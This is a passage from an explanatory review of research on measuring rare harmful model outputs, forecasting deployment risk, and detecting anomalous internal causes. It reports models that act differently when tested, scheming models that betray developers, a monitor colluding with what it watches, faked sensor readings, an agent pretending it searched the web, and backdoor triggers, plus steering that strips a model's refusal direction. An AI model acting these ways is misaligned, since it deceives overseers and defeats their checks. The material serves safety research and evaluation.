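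The splitting method also used more computing time in the comparison, taking 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as importance sampling. With both the splitting method and QLD, extreme activations may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour.

### Eliciting bad contexts

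A developer may want to see an input on which a model would misbehave, as well as an estimate of how often it misbehaves. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes an agent that behaves well in one context, $A$, but in some sense "knows" of a related context, $B$, in which it would insert a backdoor into code or ignore a security bug. The problem is to produce $B$ when given $A$.

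They find it frustrating that this is so hard, because the task is to find a string of text that makes the model do something bad, and anyone can check a candidate by running the model on it. They expect the search to require access to the model's internals. It could be used to test an AI monitor that might be colluding with the system it watches, by finding an input that makes the monitor overlook an attack. It could also be used in debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other, to find a winning counterargument that both sides systematically avoid.

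Each hit in importance sampling is an example of a bad context. The method's need to find such inputs was a drawback for ARC, but this problem requires finding them. Activation extrapolation might indicate that bad contexts exist without revealing any. AISI lists extending Wu and Hilton's results to this problem as an open research question. In January 2025, Irving, Bloom and Korbak mentioned ARC's work and several techniques for interpreting a model's internals, but wrote that none of these approaches worked yet.

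The problem also needs a tighter definition. One reader commented on the post that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model output almost anything, so some bad context always exists. The post had already acknowledged that jailbreaks should not count and that excluding them is difficult. In reply to the reader, someone suggested asking whether the AI is likely to end up behaving badly "of its own accord" when nobody is choosing inputs to attack it. That question is again about probability over an input distribution, which someone has to specify.

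*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem into 715 test tasks. In 500 of them, a program must rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model expects a different word later. In another 205, it must produce text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model. The last ten use models trained to misbehave after a trigger, such as the phrase "lovely blooming flower", a system log showing that an audit is under way, or news headlines from 2023. The program has to find the trigger given only the bad behaviour.

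The text also has to read naturally. In one story, a hiker called Max reaches a summit, and the program had to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant" as the next word. It succeeded by writing that Max "checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". In another, it had to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as the economists' verdict on a healthcare plan. It produced a nonsensical line ending in "fever headache", which exploits the medical meaning of "rash".

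A trigger's fluency also affects probability estimates. In Wu and Hilton's English distribution, gibberish is as likely as anything else, so a gibberish trigger counts as much as a fluent one. Under a distribution of realistic prompts, it would be so unlikely that it would add almost nothing to the estimate. Graham and colleagues improved the balance between fluency and effect by having a language model periodically rewrite the candidates, but found that existing methods still lacked the fluency and control that practical safety work needs.

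### From a token to a harmful act

A simple filter can stop a model from outputting one particular token, so no probability estimate is needed to prevent it. ARC acknowledges this and says the behaviour people worry about involves long chains of output or interaction with the outside world, as when a model makes a plan and carries it out.

A formally defined event can cover more than a single output token. For example, ARC suggests defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, given the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". The estimation methods are harder to extend, because QLD and the splitting method both work on the activations just before a single output token. In a plan thousands of tokens long, each token changes the activations behind all the later ones, so there is no single list of activations to model.

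Splitting also carries over to longer outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to partly written answers from larger models, adding continuations to those that look likely to end in the rare event. The estimate is unbiased because it relies on text generated by the model, not on a fitted formula.

Longer outputs also make it harder to check an estimate. Measuring an event of probability $10^{-9}$ to within 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary runs, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues. They tested their own method at that level, on models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters, by choosing events that are easier to measure. When the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the answer, each run provides the probability that the model gave the token at each step, even if the token never appears.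 Averaging these probabilities gives a precise reference value. This doesn't work when the event depends on another model's judgement of a whole answer, and they say that measuring the true probability of such a rare event would then take a prohibitive amount of computing.

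## Measuring rare harmful answers and forecasting them at deployment scale

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so a model can refuse a request 9,999 times and then comply. If the harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 10,000 times on average, a tester who makes the request 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing that answer. If a million people make the same request, about 100 of them will get the harmful answer.

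Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and gave them to five safety-trained open models without jailbreaks. For each request, they compared the answer a model gives when it always picks its most likely next token with 10,000 randomly drawn answers. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task and instructed to act as a malicious user, graded how much each answer would help. A warning that something is illegal does not count as a refusal if useful information follows.

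| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely answer (%) | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries. These figures required over three million answers per model, too many for routine testing.

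### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the computation needed to measure rare harmful answers. Wu and Hilton had used the method to vary a model's inputs, but Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and sample answers from a copy of the model that refuses less often.

They make the copy by *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, average its activations at one layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $v$ that tracks whether the model is going to refuse. While the copy writes, they remove part of each activation $h$ that lies along this direction:

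$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\,(v \cdot h)\,v.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\lambda = 1$ the direction is gone and the model rarely refuses.

Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to its weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. As an invented example, suppose the original model begins its reply with "Sure" 2 times in 10,000 and the copy does so 4 times in 10, and that both continue in the same way from there. Every reply that begins with "Sure" has a weight of 0.0002/0.4, or 0.0005. If 150 of 500 answers from the copy begin that way and are harmful, the estimate is

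$$\frac{150 \times 0.0005}{500} = 1.5 \times 10^{-4}.$$

With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answer 93% of the time.

The two models' probabilities differ slightly at every token, and the weight multiplies all these differences together. A 5% difference at each of 200 tokens changes the weight by a factor of about 17,000, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the copy's next-token probabilities with the original model's, and by having the copy write only the first part of the answer. The original model writes the rest, during which the two probabilities are equal and the weight stops changing.

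An automatic procedure chooses the steering strength, the blend and the switching point. It draws answers using many random settings, then picks the setting that gives the highest probability to the harmful answers found, after weighting. The setting chosen on a tenth of the requests was used for all of them.

The steered copy has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, so the strongest steering is not the best. When Llama-3.1-8B complied with a request about forging identity documents, it warned that this was illegal and then gave general steps "for educational purposes". A strongly steered copy that complies eagerly might almost never write such an answer, and most runs would then underestimate the risk.

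### How accurate the estimates are

Estimates from 1,000 answers per request from the steered copy generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 5 to 10% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest harmful answers, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the steered copy gives accurate estimates for those requests. Some estimates are also far too small to check, such as the $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

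The same approach worked for behaviour that the user had not asked for. Angell and colleagues wrote 20 questions to invite sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 to invite hallucination (making up facts). One of the hallucination questions was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if it scored at least 50 on both. For the two models tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination. The measured rates apply only to leading questions, which the researchers used because ordinary questions would have produced too few cases to check.

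The method did less well in October 2026, when Liu and colleagues tested it independently on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. Their own method, which splits partly written answers, had errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. But harmful answers were not very rare in this test, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and ordinary sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. On disinformation, the steered copy gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original model. Steering is supposed to make harmful answers much more common, so it failed here, and the test mainly shows that the method can fail when steering fails.

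Liu and colleagues' test on a small story-writing model is more informative because the steering worked there. The original model wrote toxic stories about 1.2 times in 100,000, while 45% of the steered copy's samples were toxic. The average estimate over 40 runs was 35% too high, and the standard deviation between runs was more than twice the average estimate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of samples (14,336) would have had a slightly smaller standard deviation, but it would have given an estimate of zero in 84% of runs, compared with 11% for the steered copy.

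To turn an importance sampling estimate into a useful bound, a developer would need to limit how large a weight can be. Blending sets only a very loose limit. If the original model supplies a tenth of the blend, each token can multiply the weight by at most 10, so the limit for a 200-token answer is $10^{200}$.

### How judge errors limit the smallest measurable rate

With either kind of sampling, the result is the rate at which the judge flags answers, and judges make mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the effect for rare content on Pinterest. Let $p$ be the true rate of harm, $s$ the share of harmful items that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

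$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

If one item in 1,000 is harmful and the judge flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the flagged items are harmless. If the true rate is one in a million, the same judge produces about 1,000 false flags for every real case. At low rates, missed cases distort the estimate much less than false flags do, since a judge that misses 10% of the harmful items lowers the estimate by only 10%.

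If $s$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for this kind of correction. For a very rare event, however, $m$ and $f$ are nearly equal, so a small error in $f$ can exceed the difference between them. By the rule of three, showing that $f$ is below one in a million requires three million answers that people have confirmed as harmless and the judge has not flagged. Without such evidence, a developer cannot rely on an estimated rate of one in a million.

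*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relation to pass-or-fail tests. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, using a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers. The developer must then show that the judge flags less than 0.59% of all answers. The judge would flag 0.50% even if the model never failed, so the test has to detect a difference of about 0.09 percentage points.

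False flags matter more when a request is tried many times, because the second column of the table above counts a request if the judge flags any one of 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would score 63%. OLMo-3-7B scored only 17.9%, so if false flags were spread evenly over its answers, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000. The judge may do worse on other models, which refuse in different words.

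In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators reviewed 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and found that 1,437 (22%) were. Many of the answers came from attacks that garble the model's output, so the judge is probably more accurate on plain requests. But one of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the paper found that its success rate depended heavily on the judge's false flags. The proposed remedies include multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, and collecting several flagged answers for each request. Having people read a few hundred of the flagged answers in Angell and colleagues' experiment would show how much its results depend on the judge.

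Steering does not solve the problem of the judge wrongly flagging harmless answers. Suppose the steered copy refuses 40% of the time and the original model almost always refuses. Each refusal from the copy then has a weight of about 2.5. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, that adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimate, which is 25 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. An estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ can be taken literally only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless answer in 200 billion.

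Searching for extreme scores on any measure also tends to find text on which the measure works badly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for stories with extreme scores on a readability formula and found highly repetitive text, including the name "Trurururu" for a friend.

The steered method can also underestimate risk if the violation threshold is lowered after sampling. In one of their story experiments, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the event's true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the samples drawn for the old threshold, the steered method gave an estimate of 12.1 in 100,000, 58% too low, because the copy had been steered towards the more extreme stories. The splitting method draws all its text from the original model, and most versions stayed within about 2% of the true probability. A developer using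 a steered copy should therefore sample again whenever the definition of harm widens.

### Different wordings of the same request

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the paraphrase "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

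Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference between the worst paraphrase and the original wording, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the difference was large. In a test on 100 of the requests, with 100 answers drawn from Llama-3.1-8B, the original wording produced a harmful answer for 11% of requests and the worst paraphrase for 61%. To predict what will happen after release, a developer therefore has to know how the risk varies across queries, including untested ones.

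### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Even a test that produces no harmful answers can show that some queries were more likely than others to produce one. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones among many more queries.

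It relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A standard use is to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from 100 years of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the relevant one is the Gumbel, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

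$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and can grow without limit while $p$ stays below 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so the forecast is

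$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

which they convert back into a probability. They justify the Gumbel assumption by analogy with other regularities in language models and by how well it fits, not by a proof that it holds for any particular model.

The calculation is easier to follow if we write $p = 10^{-L}$. The straight line then means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $L$ by the same factor. For example, with invented numbers, a test of 1,000 queries might show that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. $L$ has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds.

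| Number of queries | $L$ | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 10,000,000 (forecast) | 0.79 | 16% |

No query in the test had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, but the forecast is that a million queries will include one with about a 1 in 15 chance. The forecast is also sensitive to the value for one query in 1,000. If that value were about three times lower, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 1.3%, and if it were three times higher, the forecast would rise to 20%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

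Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer is harmful when each query gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 10,000 different queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, the same as if one such query were repeated 10,000 times.

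### How far off the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out information about it. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets, usually 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

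The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, even if all the others were off by a full order. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

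In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a keyword within that sentence. Researchers can calculate this without sampling any answers, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This forecast was also easier, because the test covered at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred answers.

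Jones and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up an assistant for a particular job. They forecast how often a model would choose the power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude for individual questions, rising to 0.19 when no prompt in the test had made the bad option more likely than not. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended use.

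The steered copy could supply better inputs for these forecasts, since it estimates the probability of any harmful answer instead of one sentence. Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their 7,725 paraphrases. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The experiment used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the paraphrases were split at random, so nearly every request had different wordings in both groups. The experiment therefore tests forecasts for new wordings of the same requests, and a new kind of request could be much harder to predict.

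### When the worst queries are of a different kind

The extrapolation assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment belong to the same population as the riskiest ones in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when this assumption is false. If one prompt in 100 million uses a trick that usually works, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, whose scores may contain no information about the trick, so extending it further does not help.

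Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. The first is noise from the few scores used to fit the line. When those scores are placed in the usual way, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. The second comes from curvature, because a non-exponential tail bends away from the line in one direction or the other. The third arises when a rare kind of input is missing from the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

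They then tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. That is only about eight times as many prompts, a far smaller increase than from a test to a real deployment.

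These were still random splits of one collection, and the same people were writing the prompts. In another experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest family of attempts to extract it. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases if the deployment is large enough.

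One proposal is to make the model easier to forecast by training it until a line through its highest test scores predicts the scores on a larger set. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the WildChat prompts. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, the forecasts improved greatly, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Even with the safeguard, a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

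The forecast also treats queries as independent draws, which fails when users adapt. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request and try again, and someone who finds a wording that works may publish it. A prompt that made up one query in 100 million can then become one in 1,000 within a day. Angell and colleagues found that the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings was far more dangerous than the original, which suggests that finding a wording that works takes little skill. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive users or any other shift in the queries.

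Both methods would give misleading results for a model that behaves differently under test. If the model refuses more firmly whenever a prompt looks like part of a benchmark, its elicitation probabilities on those prompts are low, and extrapolating from them forecasts low risk in deployment too. Importance sampling would correctly estimate the probability of a harmful answer to the benchmark prompt, but not to the prompts the model receives in deployment. Both methods therefore give estimates without guarantees, and a forecast that has been accurate over three orders of magnitude may fail over the next three.

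Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write it instead. An automated grader counts the misbehaviour in these replies and, later, in real use. The new model is also less likely to identify these conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

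Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. The largest error was for cases where a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, the releases were only months apart and the models had broadly similar uses.

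This is the most realistic check of the forecasts in this field, but it relies on counting cases, so it can only measure behaviour that is common enough to count. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That would still miss failures that depend on a new ability, such as access to a new tool, if nothing in the old conversations would prompt the model to use it.

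## Flagging behaviour that has unusual internal causes

Besides testing a model before release, a developer can check its outputs as it produces them. Nobody can list every dangerous output in advance, but *mechanistic anomaly detection* doesn't need such a list, or a desired property such as honesty to check for. It flags an output if the model seems to have produced it for reasons that were absent on trusted data, the cases where people are confident that the model behaved properly. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who helped to develop the idea, describes the aim as detecting bad behaviour without "having to know exactly what it looks like".

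### The diamond in the vault

The idea grew out of the problem of getting a model to report information that it has internally but that its predictions don't show. ARC described this problem in its December 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In ARC's example, a model predicts what cameras in a vault will show after a series of actions, and a planner chooses the actions whose predicted pictures look best. The vault holds a diamond. Locking the door leads to a picture of the diamond, but so does taping a photograph of it in front of each lens. In the second case, the model may have internal information that the diamond will be stolen, but its predicted pictures don't show this.

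Rewarding correct answers may not be enough to make a model honest. Suppose a developer asks the model whether the diamond is safe, and rewards correct answers only when people can check them. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that predicts which answer people would accept would both get full reward. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled, and training contains no such cases. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

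ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) looks at how a model reaches its prediction that a diamond will appear on camera. The developer collects cases in which the diamond appears and nobody has tampered with anything, then finds the normal reason it appears. Roughly, that reason is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal reason no longer applies.

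More formally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts an undisturbed diamond. On trusted data, $f$ varies around its average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to work out how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the causes that explain the variation on trusted data. A strange input that the model handles in the usual way should pass, while an ordinary-looking input that it handles strangely should not.

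Trusted data may still contain a few bad cases, so ARC picks a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than their share. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the trusted cases could be the full set of good reasons. The developer flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. Suppose the diamond appears safe for reason A in 70% of trusted cases, for B in 29.95% and for C in 0.05%, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. A and B together explain 99.95% of the trusted cases, which is above the required 99.9%, so a new case that depends on C gets flagged. The rule fails if good reasons are as rare as bad ones. With a billion equally common good reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, any one of them could be left out, so every case would be flagged.

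Nobody has a method for finding such explanations in a large model, and ARC saw a good chance that none exists. The detectors researchers have tested use statistics about the model's internals instead.

### Unusual but harmless, and harmful but usual

The developer doesn't have to define every dangerous behaviour, but the detector flags unusual causes, which may be harmless. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, and then a robber turns up and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. The first commenter on Christiano's 2022 post argued that the typical important case looks like this one. A former ARC researcher expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, whereas others at ARC thought that only something more outlandish would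 cause them. It is hard to say who is right without a working algorithm.

ARC replied that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people at many tasks, and that for a model that might turn on its developers, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. ARC's most ambitious reply is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, that one fact explains both sensors' readings, whether or not the AI had to fight off a robber. Tampering affects the readings without involving the diamond. A detector could therefore look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet.

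A later version of this idea relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI fakes both sensor readings and someone deletes half its actions from the plan, the model should predict that the readings conflict. Deleting half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but both readings would show that it was gone. The former researcher points out that an honest AI may also have to defend the sensors against a robber who wants to tamper with them. Deleting half of that defence leaves some sensors exposed, so the readings conflict. ARC has no solution to this yet.

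Dangerous behaviour can also have familiar causes. A computer-use agent that deletes too much when a user asks it to clean up may be reasoning just as it does when it cleans up correctly. The former researcher makes the same point about scheming. A model that behaves well in training to gain power later, and then betrays its developers, has acted for the same reason throughout. ARC hopes that the two behaviours would still differ internally. On trusted data, the model's answers change with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas in a betrayal they change with its strategy. This difference would not help if the trusted data already contained small, unnoticed acts of sabotage.

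*TMT* (2026), which tests ways to detect hidden triggers in robot control systems, notes that a hijacked robot can look ordinary while moving towards the wrong object, and that a harmless but unfamiliar task can look anomalous.

ARC often studies an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model can do the same task as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, and the detector has to flag these cases without running the slow model. This defines an anomaly but doesn't provide a way to find one. The former researcher gives the example of a fast chess program and a slow one that searches every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to see which parts of their computations correspond.

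### How a practical detector works

Most detectors follow the same procedure:

1. Run the model on trusted cases and record features of its internal computation, usually activations.
2. Fit a description of how these features normally vary.
3. Score each new case by how far its features depart from that description.
4. Flag the case if its score exceeds a threshold.

A common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If $h$ is the list of activations for a new case, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance on trusted data, it is

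$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu)}.$$

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 2, their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 2.1. If one equals 2 and the other −2, the distance is about 8.9. Neither value would look odd on its own, but the two activations normally rise together and here they have moved in opposite directions.

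The developer can set the threshold so that, say, only 1% of trusted cases exceed it. This controls the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, as long as future harmless cases resemble the trusted ones. It doesn't control the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous cases that the detector fails to flag.

### The quirky language models

To test a detector, researchers need a model that is known to work in two different ways. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of questions whose prompts included a character's name. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name came from an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule when it came from a "Bob-like" group. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection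 via Functional Attribution*, describe the faulty rule for addition, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

The trusted data contained only Alice-like cases, which used four of the names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used the hardest quarter and names the detector had not seen. In an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, detectors did very well, averaging 0.95 on the measure described below. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score there just by spotting the name. Adding names made the task harder on some question sets.

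Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of features, including the activations themselves, estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, and features from sparse autoencoders. They also tried a probe trained to recognise misconceptions and a measure of how easily rephrasing the question changed the answer. The scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density of cases around a new case with the density around its neighbours. "Online" detectors could use only trusted data before the test, as they would if they had to catch the first anomaly. "Offline" detectors could also use the whole set of test cases, without labels showing which were anomalous.

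The results are in AUROC, the chance that a random Bob-like case gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average over detectors and the best result for each task. An asterisk means that, according to Johnston and colleagues, the model did not properly learn the quirk, so a low figure there is not evidence of a poor detector.

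| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
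| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

Detection was good on arithmetic and mixed elsewhere, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. The most worrying result was on city populations, where both models learned the quirk but detectors that worked well on Mistral did no better than chance on Llama. The "best" columns overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer without labelled anomalies couldn't know which detector to pick. The science questions were an unusually hard test, since nearly all the trusted answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers were "false".

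Using more varied features didn't solve the problem. Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and combining them with estimates of each part's effect didn't help. Offline detectors did better, and the strongest averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On Mistral, that detector still scored 0.93 when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. This suggests it was responding to more than wrong answers, as intended, but it also means it flagged correct answers.

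### Detectors from 2026

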